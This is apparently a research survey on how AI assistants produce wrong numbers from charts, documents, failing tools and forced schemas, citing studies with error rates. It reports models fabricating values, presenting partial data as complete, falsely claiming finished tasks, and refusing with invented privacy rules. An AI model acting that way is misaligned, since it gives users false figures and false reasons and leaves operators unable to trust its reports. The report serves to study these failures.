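Most of the models still had the problem on plots where they had transcribed both numbers correctly. An assistant can therefore attach numbers to the wrong lines even after reading them correctly, so asking it to read out the numbers in a chart is not a sufficient check. Cropping and enlarging the area around A raised GPT-6.1 Sol to 99% on the difficult plots and Claude Opus 5.5 to 81%. For the open models, Kawakatsu and colleagues tried 11 remedies that did not involve retraining, including a tool that returned the correct value, and none removed the problem.

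The same thing happened with air pressure charts, scatter plots and real terrain maps. The study did not include web page screenshots, but a screenshot of the Mill Bridge page could well cause similar trouble if the flood warning level of 3.80 m appeared closer to the words "Current level" than the actual reading did.

Many charts don't print their values, so the model has to estimate them from the height of a bar or the course of a line. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) found that inaccurate values were the main source of error, at 22.8% for GPT-5.1. Another 10.1% came from data points that GPT-5.1 reported but that weren't in the chart. The models found bar charts easiest and area charts hardest. *PlotPick* (2026) reports a score of 93.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six common types of chart and 71.8% on twelve others. Both scores count a value as correct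 if it is within 5% of the true one, so a river level of 3.42 m could be read as anything from 3.25 m to 3.59 m. That tolerance is reasonable for reading a curve, but when an assistant writes "3.57 m", the reader can't tell that the last two digits are an estimate.

### When memorised knowledge overrides the page

A model may have memorised a number for the thing the page describes. The memorised number and the one on the page then compete, and the model may write the memorised one even though the correct value is in its context.

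Wu and colleagues set up this competition deliberately. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and the years of historical events, each with a document that contained the answer. Six models answered first from memory and then with the document, either unchanged or with the answer altered. In the drug, sports and news documents, for example, the researchers multiplied the correct number by factors from 0.1 to 10.

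When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, the models stuck to their memory in only 4% to 7% of cases, which is the study's most reassuring result for people who ask about ordinary, accurate pages. In another 6% to 17% of cases, the answer matched neither source. For example, GPT-4o was asked when a congressman became chairman of a House committee. It answered 1975 from memory, but when given an altered document with the year 1987, it answered 1977.

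When the document was altered and the model's memory was right, Claude Opus kept its own answer 59% of the time and GPT-4o 33%. Wu and colleagues count this as a success because the model avoided a false statement about the world. But someone who asked what the document contained would consider it an error, because the number the model reported was not in the document.

For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for psychiatric disorders, was 20 mg. The correct maximum for the use in question was 30 mg.

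| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o correctly rejected 300 mg, but it replaced that figure with another wrong one and accepted 45 mg. This fits the general pattern Wu and colleagues found. The model adopted a document's value less often when that value was further from its own answer, and when it had given its own answer a high probability.

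Some of the study's data is wrong. For example, it lists 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require an average speed of about 730 km/h. A few errors like that would not change the overall pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between the models.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes a newer test that uses a football database and an altered copy in which, for example, a club has a different stadium and a player is slightly taller or shorter. The model isn't told which version it has, and the correct answer is always the one in the tables it received. Small changes to numbers are a good test of reading because they don't look suspicious. A model that gives a player's real height instead of the altered one has probably used its memory.

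Other recent work examines the opposite problem, in which a model gives up a correct answer because of a false passage. In one example from *FutureBench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered "17 years" without a passage, then changed to "15 years" when given a passage containing that figure and a prompt called Verify. The researchers selected 31 cases in which the model could answer correctly from memory and asked it to state the relevant facts from memory, compare them with the passage and then answer. It still gave the false answer in 27 of them, without mentioning the conflict. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) likewise describes models repeating a wrong retrieved fact "with no sign of doubt". It proposes combining the probabilities from the model's memory with those from the document. This greatly reduced such errors in its tests, but only where the model's memory already contained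 something about the subject.

These results suggest that memory is a minor cause of wrong numbers when the page is accurate and was read properly. The risk is greatest for well-known figures that have recently changed, such as a tax rate, a city's population or a world record, because the old value appears many times in the model's training data. The risk is close to zero for the current level at Mill Bridge, which no model could have memorised.

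### When there is nothing to copy

In the original Mill Bridge example, the page arrived with "Current level: -- m". The model can match the user's question to the right place in the payload, but it finds two dashes there instead of a number and still has to write something next.

The probabilities below are invented to illustrate how the model might continue after beginning its answer with "The River Hallow at Mill Bridge currently". The middle column is for a page that contained the correct reading, and the last column is for one that contained the dashes.

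| Next part of the answer | Reading on the page (3.42) | Reading missing |
|---|---|---|
| "stands at" | 95% | 95% |
| First digit | 3: 99% | 2: 40% |
| Decimal point | 99% | 97% |
| First decimal | 4: 99% | 8: 12% |
| Second decimal | 2: 99% | 7: 11% |
| "m" | 99% | 99% |

The words and the unit are almost equally certain in both columns, because they depend on how people write about river levels, not on the level itself. The columns differ mainly in the digits. Multiplying the last five rows gives the probability of the complete figure once the model has written "stands at". With the reading on the page, the probability of "3.42 m" is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 95%. With the reading missing, the probability of "2.87 m" is 0.40 × 0.97 × 0.12 × 0.11 × 0.99, or about 0.5%.

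So the model was very unlikely to write 2.87 in particular, but almost certain to write some level in metres with a decimal point. The true level, 3.42, is no more likely for being correct. If the model gives a first digit of 3 a probability of 25% and each of the two correct decimal digits 10%, it will write 3.42 about once in 400 answers.

A model that groups digits would write "87" as a single token, with a hundred options for the pair instead of ten for each decimal. The probability of "87" would still be about 1.3%, which is 12% of 11%.

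The draw is weighted by what the model learned from other gauge pages, so a believable level such as 2.87 m is far more likely than one such as 61.94 m.

Another influence may be a general preference for low digits. In many collections of real-world numbers, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large collection of training text. They then gave six open models problems whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often. Mistral 7B often wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time instead of the expected 10%, and it wrote 8 and 9 too rarely. The preference was even stronger in the first incorrect digit of each wrong answer.

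The researchers traced most of this preference to a small group of components in the model's later layers. Switching those components off corrected some of the wrong answers, which is better evidence of a cause than the similarity between the two patterns alone. However, the problems were mainly arithmetic and the models were small. The study makes it likely that habits from training shape the digits when a model is unsure, but it doesn't measure how much they affect the number a model writes when a value is missing from a document.

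If the software always picks the most likely token, the model may give the same invented level every time someone asks. If it picks tokens at random, ten attempts would probably give mostly different levels. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether the model would repeat the figure.

If a model is going to say that the reading is missing, it usually has to start before it reaches the digits. It could begin its answer with "The page did not include a current reading" just as easily as with "The River Hallow". Once it has written "currently stands at", nearly everything that could come next in ordinary English is a number. A model that reasons in writing before it answers has more opportunity to notice the dashes, and its training strongly influences which opening it is likely to write.

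A model that notices a gap in the data still doesn't have the missing value. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) compared original tables that contained errors, the same tables with the errors marked, and repaired versions. Marking the errors changed accuracy only slightly. Three systems that used code to answer were 39 to 59 percentage points more accurate with the repaired tables than with the marked ones. In the river gauge example, marking the dashes wouldn't lead the model to 3.42 m, but it might make the model report that the reading was missing.

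### Whether the model registers that the value is missing

The last column of the probability table shows when a model may be guessing. A model gives each digit a high probability when it has a value to copy, but spreads the probability over many digits when it doesn't. This information about its uncertainty is available while it writes the number, but is lost when the software picks one digit and discards the rest. Averaging the probabilities over the whole answer would also hide it, because most of the tokens are ordinary words that the model was sure about.

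However, a model can give a high probability to a wrong number. This can happen when it matches the question to the flood warning level and copies 3.80, or when it copies 342 m from text that lost its decimal point before reaching the model.

Researchers have also looked for signs inside the model before it writes anything. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues separated the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models into features, patterns that tend to go with a particular concept. Some features became active when a question named a person, film, city or song that the model could give correct facts about, and others when the name was unfamiliar. By artificially changing these features, the researchers could make a model refuse a question about a familiar person or invent facts about an unfamiliar one.

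Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, a made-up person. This can go wrong when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Anthropic attributes this to the familiar name suppressing the refusal.

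These findings concern facts that a model recalls from training, and they apply only partly to documents, because recognising a name is different from having the value in the context. No model knows the River Hallow, which is invented, but a model can answer correctly about it if the page includes the reading. Recognising the Thames doesn't help if the page for a Thames gauge shows two dashes in place of the reading. If the mechanism that Anthropic describes also operates when a model reads documents, a missing value would be more likely to lead to a guess on a page about a famous river than on one about an obscure river. This would be worth testing, since people may trust an assistant more on famous subjects.

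A warning sign for documents would need to reflect whether the text the model received contains what the user asked for. Kawakatsu and colleagues come closest to looking for such a sign. They examined the internal activity of three open models on plots where the nearest label was misleading, to see whether it contained the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. They could not recover the correct answer more often than chance from the activity just before the model answered. If this holds more widely, a model that attaches a number to the wrong line may have no internal trace of the right answer for a monitoring program to find.

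It may not hold more widely. Kawakatsu and colleagues cite another study that recovered the correct positions of points in an image from models that answered incorrectly, although it looked at an earlier stage of processing. And in all these plots the right number was visible and the model misused it, whereas at Mill Bridge there was no number. An absence could be easier to detect. Claude recognised one when a developer asked it to describe a tutorial page that had arrived without its text. But the developer was asking about what the payload contained. A user who asks how high the river is wants the level, and the dashes will affect the answer only if the model takes them to mean that there is no reading.

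## What models do when a read fails

Researchers can test how a model treats a missing value through fault injection, which means breaking a tool on purpose and comparing the model's reply with what the tool returned. Sethi and colleagues used this method on requests for single values. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used it on longer tasks, in which a model works through files and databases in several steps. In both studies, the worst results came from tools that reported success but returned bad data. The studies seem to disagree about incomplete data, which did little harm in the first and the most harm in the second.

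### Requests for a single value

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as the balance of a bank account, the stock of a product or a patient's latest haemoglobin result. The accounts, products and patients were fictional, so no model could have memorised the answers. The main model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call a tool. Every call, including retries, returned the same unusable payload, so the only correct reply was to say that it could not get the value.

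A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the replies under four labels. These examples illustrate the labels using the Mill Bridge page, which came back with two dashes instead of a level.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | "The page came back without a current reading, so I can't tell you the level." |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I'm not permitted to access river data." |
| Hedged | "The level appears to be 2.87 m, but this may be unreliable." |
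| Fabrication | "The level is 2.87 m." |

Sethi and colleagues add up the fabrications and unfaithful refusals and call the total the dishonest rate. They use "dishonest" to describe the reply, and did not test whether the model intended to deceive. Hedged replies were very rare, which matters for the later question of why wrong numbers sound so certain.

The main results cover 688 of the requests. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's description, so a reply such as "I can't look that up" could have been true.

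The researchers tried different system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives to its assistant. A neutral prompt described only the task. A deployment prompt, written like one for a commercial product, also told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With the deployment prompt, 97 of the 688 replies (14.10%) were dishonest.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment prompt |
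|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | Success | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | Success | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | Success | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | Success | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Text that broke off before the value | Success | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
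| A timeout | Error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

With the deployment prompt, all 97 dishonest replies came from the 516 unsignalled failures, a rate of about 19%, and none came from the 172 signalled ones. The overall rate of 14.10% therefore depends on the mix of failures, and Sethi and colleagues chose six unsignalled types and two signalled ones. The same model would have a lower rate in a company whose tools nearly always report their errors.

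The table also shows that the model did worst when something else was in the missing value's place. Redacted values account for 39 of the 97 dishonest replies. The published rates count a reply that repeats the text it found, such as "[REDACTED]" for a balance, the same as one that invents a precise dollar amount. The 14.10% therefore probably overstates how often the model gave a believable wrong number. Outdated values are still a particular worry because they can look exactly like current ones.

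The two dashes at Mill Bridge fall somewhere between the empty result and the garbled one.

### The effect of the system prompt

In this test, telling a model to rely on its tool raised its fabrication rate from 8.43% to 13.95%. The rate also rose in three other models, by about 6 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and by 15 to 17 points in two smaller models. This is probably because the instruction is worded as if the tool had returned a value. A stricter version of the instruction did not raise the rate further, with a result of 12.06%.

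Many companies build on an agent framework rather than writing these instructions from scratch. A framework is a software kit that connects a model to tools and often includes a ready-made system prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none covered what the model should do if a tool returned an error or an unusable result, and they then tested three of them.

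| System prompt | Replies | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 688 | 10.17% |
| Deployment | 688 | 14.10% |
| smolagents | 688 | 12.06% |
| LlamaIndex | 1,014 | 13.41% |
| CrewAI | 2,550 | 24.67% |

CrewAI's prompt had the highest rate and, according to the researchers, the most forceful demand for a final answer. But they tested CrewAI and LlamaIndex with a different procedure, in which the model wrote a single reply to a prepared exchange and could not call the tool again. They also included requests beyond the 688 used for the other prompts. Models fabricated under all three frameworks, but these differences make it unfair to rank the frameworks by their rates. Adding an explicit way to report failure, a remedy described in the section on checks, lowered the rate for all three.

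### A total from half of the rows

To get closer to real work, Kaynar and colleagues gave models real files, databases and a small web server on the same computer, with 30 tasks that each needed two to seven tool calls. They then made a particular call go wrong. For example, the operating system might refuse access to a file, or a database query might return only some of its rows. Unlike the requests in Sethi's study, every task could still be solved another way, such as by using a second copy of the data.

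The researchers ran four models through every suitable combination of task and fault three times, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct answer. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value. It counted as an honest failure if the model reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
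|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved similar shares of the tasks, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A model's skill at working around a fault is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fabricate when it can't work around one.

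The type of fault mattered even more than the model.

| Fault | Reported status | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | Success | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Success | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Error | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Error | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Error | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
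| Program ended with an error | Error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Error | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Error | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one of the runs with a partial result, the task was to find a company's total revenue. The tool returned half the rows and reported success. The model added them up and replied "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750.

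Kaynar and colleagues call this behaviour silent ingestion. The model accepts damaged data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on it. Its later steps may all be correct. In the revenue example, 32,000 is the right sum of the rows the model received, but the model wrongly describes it as the sum "across all rows". They classify this as fabrication, although the model invented nothing. The same error produced the 1.6 mm of rainfall from the first 200 rows of the gauge's file. Scaling up would not have corrected the revenue figure either, because doubling 32,000 gives $64,000.

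### Evidence for silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues counted retries to test whether models fabricate to finish a task after several failed attempts. With partial or malformed data, models repeated the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication, so most fabrication did not follow many retries. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether more retries would have helped.

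The researchers also report that fabrication fell as retries rose, for faults that trying again could not fix.

| Retries of a call that visibly failed | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The differences in the table mostly reflect the type of fault, so they are weak evidence that retrying reduces fabrication. A call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so all the runs with partial data fall into the first row and raise its fabrication rate. When a tool refused permission or required a login, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the model retried.

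A separate experiment gives better evidence because it changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the point of failure the same. Models fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a refusal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B the difference was small, 37% with partial data and 33% with a refusal, so a clear error message seems to help a weak model very little.

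Kaynar and colleagues also repeated the main test without letting the models reason in writing before acting. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when the results were partial. With written reasoning, the models apparently reported failure in some cases where they would otherwise have given a wrong answer, probably because they had a chance to detect that the data looked incomplete.

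Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) asked open models questions that needed a tool, such as the current time in a particular village, but gave them no tool. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B made up a tool or its output in 5.1% of replies with reasoning off and 8.8% with it on. When it had a tool that was useless for the question, the rates were 46.6% and 50.7%. Reasoning may help a model inspect data that has arrived, as in Kaynar's tests, but help less, or even do harm, when nothing has arrived.

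### A missing value and missing rows

Sethi and colleagues found that text that broke off early was among the least harmful failures, with 3 of 86 replies dishonest (3.5%). Kaynar and colleagues found that partial results were the most harmful fault, at 38.3%. Both payloads are incomplete, but they leave the model in very different positions, as two questions about the gauge illustrate.

| | The value is missing | Some rows are missing |
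|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the current level? | What is the total rainfall in the file? |
| Complete payload | "Current level: 3.42 m" | 6, 4, 9 and 3 mm |
| Payload received | "Current lev" | 6 and 4 mm |
| How the model could still give a number | Invent a level | Add up the rows it has |
| Likely wrong answer | Any plausible level | 10 mm (correct: 22 mm) |

In the first case, the text stops in the middle of a word and contains no number to report, so the gap is obvious and the model can give a figure only by making one up. In the second case, the payload is tidy and the question has an obvious answer, but careful arithmetic produces the wrong total. The results are compatible because models usually report the failure when the gap is visible, but often don't when enough material remains for a calculation.

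This explanation compares two separate studies, and nobody has yet tested both kinds of gap with the same models and questions. The 38.3% also covers runs in which the faulty tool was the web server, where the fault changed the size of the numbers instead of removing rows. The fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs in which it occurred, for example because the query returned only one row, so the rate for data that was actually damaged was probably higher.

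The studies also differ on signalled failures, which led to no fabrication with Sethi's deployment prompt but to fabrication rates of 6% to 15% in Kaynar's study. In Sethi's study, the model had nowhere else to look and could report the error. In Kaynar's, it went on to try other files and tools, and any mistake along the way counted as fabrication. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the model never made the faulty call, so any wrong answer in those runs had some other cause.

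He, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *SSCBench* that researchers who inject faults can blame a model for ignoring evidence it had not yet received. In one of their faults, a tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it has not. The model could discover this by looking up the booking, but it may not look until after it has told the customer that the change went through. In 44 runs, the model relied on false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the model first used the information in only 17 of those runs.

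By that standard, a model that receives "[REDACTED]" and presents it as a balance has clearly made a mistake, because the payload shows that the value was withheld. A model that adds up half of the rows may have had no evidence that there were more. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that many tools return only the first page of results, or stop at a fixed number, without indicating what they left out. The model could still ask for a row count, or describe its answer as the total of the rows it received, which would be true whether or not any were missing.

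A model can also create a partial table itself. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a working system in which the model listed only 55 of the 74 rows it should have. When the user asked a follow-up question, the model filtered those 55 rows instead of the full set. Every row was real, so checking individual entries would not have revealed the problem. In 96 of the 99 failed replies in the main test of this set-up, almost all the rows were genuine, but the set was wrong.

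### Silent failures in live services

The tools in Sethi's study were stubs, small programs that return a prepared response, so the study shows how a model reacts to a failure but not how often real tools fail without reporting it.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in commercial data services. One service searches for people by job and company size. A search for "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" found none. When the size was written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the limit and returned 160,884 people, as many as a search with no size limit. The service reported all of these searches as successful.

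The 160,884 is more dangerous than the zero because it looks like a normal result and is the correct answer to a different question from the one the user asked. A zero might prompt a careful model to check whether a country's mid-sized companies really have no vice presidents.

Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered requests to services from 27 companies. When a service listed its accepted values or formats in a form that software could check, all 111 bad requests produced an error. When it described them only in prose, 44 of 61 failed without an error. Whether the model would receive a warning therefore depended largely on how the service was designed.

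The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that used such services. After a silent failure, the models detected the problem in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they reported that no matching records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. These rates apply to difficult cases, because the researchers chose services that had not fully published the terms they accept. Several of the researchers work for Monid, which sells access to the services through a single connection and supplied that connection for the tests.

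Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found similar problems in scientific databases. They confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 tools, most often because data or fields were missing. Fifty-two began in a database's interface for other software, and 25 in the code connecting that interface to the model. They observed that their model usually reported a failed login or an unavailable service, but often did not mention that a list might be incomplete. This informal observation covers only one small Google model, but it fits the results from the controlled studies.

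### False reasons for refusing

A model can withhold a number and still mislead the user by giving the wrong reason. If an assistant blames privacy rules for a failed database query, the user may give up or ask for permission they already have. The company sees what looks like a proper refusal and has no reason to repair the database.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 12 stub tools and 30 routine requests, such as for a customer's order history or a patient's allergies. The tools reported success but returned an empty list, a blank value, an unfamiliar error code or a record with most of its fields missing. Neither the tools nor the system prompt contained any rule against sharing the data.

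With a neutral system prompt, only one of 396 usable replies gave a false policy reason. Singh then added common safety wording that told the model to put privacy first and not to share restricted information, and the number rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records, and none concerned financial or operational data such as account balances and stock levels. Someone who asks for a river level is very unlikely to receive such a reply.

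Singh describes no runs in which the tools worked, so it isn't certain that the failures caused the refusals. A model told to protect confidential information might have refused to read out a medical record even if the tool had returned it. The model would still be wrong to claim that a rule forbids reading it out, but the fault would lie partly with the vague instruction.

Sethi and colleagues also found few false reasons, between 0% and 1.74% depending on the prompt, when they counted only requests that the tool could handle. Including the other requests can inflate the count, because the judging model labelled many refusals as unfaithful when the tool did not offer the requested information. A person checked ten of these refusals and agreed with none of the labels.

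Singh's overall fabrication rate is 56.6%, four times the dishonest rate with Sethi's deployment prompt. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as fabrication. Singh includes replies that present an empty payload as a real finding, such as "no transactions found". That is a serious error if the query failed, but a working tool also returns an empty list when there are no transactions. One request is to check whether a company has any audit flags this year. A model could naturally read an empty list there as "none", whereas a missing bank balance can't mean "none", because an account always has a balance. Most of these replies could have been given without inventing a number, so the 56.6% is a better measure of how models interpret empty results than of how often they make up figures.

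### When the tool contradicts memory

A model can also ignore the output of a tool that worked. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 750 requests about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. Each tool returned a value that differed from the one a model was likely to have memorised, such as an unexpected share price, so a model that gave any other value had ignored its tool. That counts as a misreading in this report, because the right value was in the context.

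Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the result in fewer than 6% of requests. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 70B, at 11%, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 30%. Models invented details less often, and none did so more than 2.42% of the time. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models seldom answer from memory instead of from an accurate document.

Models far more often failed to call the tool. xAI's Grok 4.3 did best, but it still made no valid call in 11.8% of the requests that needed one. The highest rate was 28.5%, excluding two models that made no valid calls on any of these requests. For one of those two, the software that reads the model's tool calls may have been partly responsible. Some of the two models' answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible values, so a reference to a tool in an answer does not prove that the model used it.

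Models ignored results most often in finance. Among the 17 better models, the typical rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. These rates come from a strict text comparison, which can count a correct value as ignored if the model writes it in a different form. Soni suggests that models sometimes use familiar share prices and company valuations in place of the tool's values.

### How far the results apply to current models

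Other models did most of the grading in these studies, and models can be poor judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether models could recognise when an agent had falsely claimed to finish a task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 in the larger of two sets of tasks. The judges tended to trust confident closing language.

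Judging was easier in the two main studies because Sethi's judge was given the payload and Kaynar's was given the correct answer. Two different judges agreed on 94% of a sample of Kaynar's runs. Sethi and colleagues checked their judge less thoroughly, with one person reviewing 30 replies, and the judge came from the same family as the model it graded. These weaknesses could shift the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 0% and 45%.

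The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Sethi's main model dates from 2025, and two of Singh's four are versions of GPT-4o, from 2024. Kaynar and colleagues tested the more recent DeepSeek-V4, but also two old Llama models. None of the three studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used larger and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some faults, the tool gave no error message and returned well-formed but wrong data, such as a negative number of items in stock. Temporary faults disappeared if the model called the tool again. When a fault was permanent, the model had to use another tool or, if there was none, admit that it could not complete the task.

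| Tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.00% | 71.25% |
| Signalled, temporary | 49.00% | 59.75% |
| Signalled, permanent | 27.00% | 30.00% |
| Unsignalled, temporary | 5.75% | 6.75% |
| Unsignalled, permanent | 6.00% | 9.00% |

A model should be able to overcome a temporary fault easily by repeating the call. Both models repeated the call fairly often after an error message but very rarely after wrong data, which suggests that they seldom detected the wrong data. A warning in the system prompt that tools might fail helped considerably, raising Gemini's result for temporary faults that gave no error message to 43.25%.

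These figures measure recovery, so they can't replace the fabrication rates from the other studies. A model that reported a problem when it could have tried again would count as failing the task, just like a model that repeated the negative stock figure.

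## How the requested format can force an invented value

In most of the tests described so far, the model replied in ordinary sentences, so it could write that a value was missing. But many companies feed the reply straight into another program. A flood dashboard, for example, can plot a number but not a sentence explaining that a page loads by script. Developers therefore ask for structured output, a reply made up of named fields that software can read.

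### A form with no place for "not available"

A schema lists the fields of such a reply and the kind of value that belongs in each. A developer who wants the level at Mill Bridge might write this one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "station": { "type": "string" },
    "current_level_m": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["station", "current_level_m"]
}
```

The "required" line makes both fields compulsory. When the page shows two dashes instead of a reading, no honest reply fits the schema. Leaving out the level breaks the rule about required fields, and neither "not available" nor null (JSON's empty value) is a number. An invented level of 2.87 meets every rule. So does 0 or -1, but the dashboard would plot either one as a real reading.

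If the schema appears only in the prompt, the model can still write an explanation instead. Constrained decoding prevents this. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a valid reply to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities proportionally so that they add up to 100%. *To Know is to Construct* (2026) gives the formula for this rescaling.

The probabilities below are invented, and show what this could do at the point where the model has to begin the level.

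| Next token | Before the restriction | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| null | 60% | 0% |
| Quotation mark, to begin "not available" | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| Any other start of a number | 6% | 60% |

Here the model had put 90% of the probability on reporting the value as missing, but it writes a number because the requested format requires one. The reply looks just like one with a number copied from the page.

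A format can also prevent the model from reasoning before it answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared several kinds of structured output on maths problems. When forced to answer through a function call, the model usually wrote only the values for the call, with no reasoning before them. Kaynar and colleagues found more fabrication when models could not reason in writing, so a forced call might well make a model more likely to invent a missing river level, although neither study tested that.

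Passing the schema check is weak evidence that the values are right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong, for various reasons.

### Thirteen models and a missing crowd

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether the requested format changes how often models invent things. Thirteen models received social media posts with engagement figures, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. They had to describe how people were reacting, although the posts didn't contain that information.

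The question came in three formats. The first was prose. The second was a schema in which every field allowed an escape value, such as "insufficient_evidence" or null. The third was a schema whose fields were required and had no escape value. Most models answered 40 times in each format.

| Model | Fabricated in prose | With an escape value | With required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
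| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The evidence is clearest for GPT-5.5, which fabricated once in 40 answers when it wrote prose and every time when it had to fill in required fields. It reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed themes from replies it had never received. A program scored the structured answers and another model judged the prose, but that difference can't explain so large a gap.

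The open-weight results are limited evidence about the effect of required fields, because eight of the nine models mostly guessed regardless of format. They already fabricated values in at least 82% of their prose answers, which left little room for required fields to raise the rate.

The Claude models differed sharply. Haiku, the smallest, refused all 40 times to fill in the required fields and explained why in prose. Opus refused in 39 of 53 attempts. Sonnet, which is between them in size, usually filled in the form. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training, not size. This is plausible, but the study had no information about how Anthropic trained the models.

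A second test used 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it replied in prose or was given an escape value. It invented something in every reply with required fields, though what it invented depended on the field.

| Required field | What the field accepts | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's mood | One word from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
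| Main complaints | A list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Any text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 wrote in the quotation field that no quote was available, but the fixed list of moods had no such option. The Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format. Sonnet, however, had invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of its structured replies, so a good result on one subject is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

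If Haiku honestly refuses in a paragraph of prose, a program that expects JSON will report an error, and the company may then choose a model that always fills in the form. With the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The program would still fail, but a developer could see why. Across all the models and formats, only GPT-5.5 with an escape value avoided both fabrication and broken replies.

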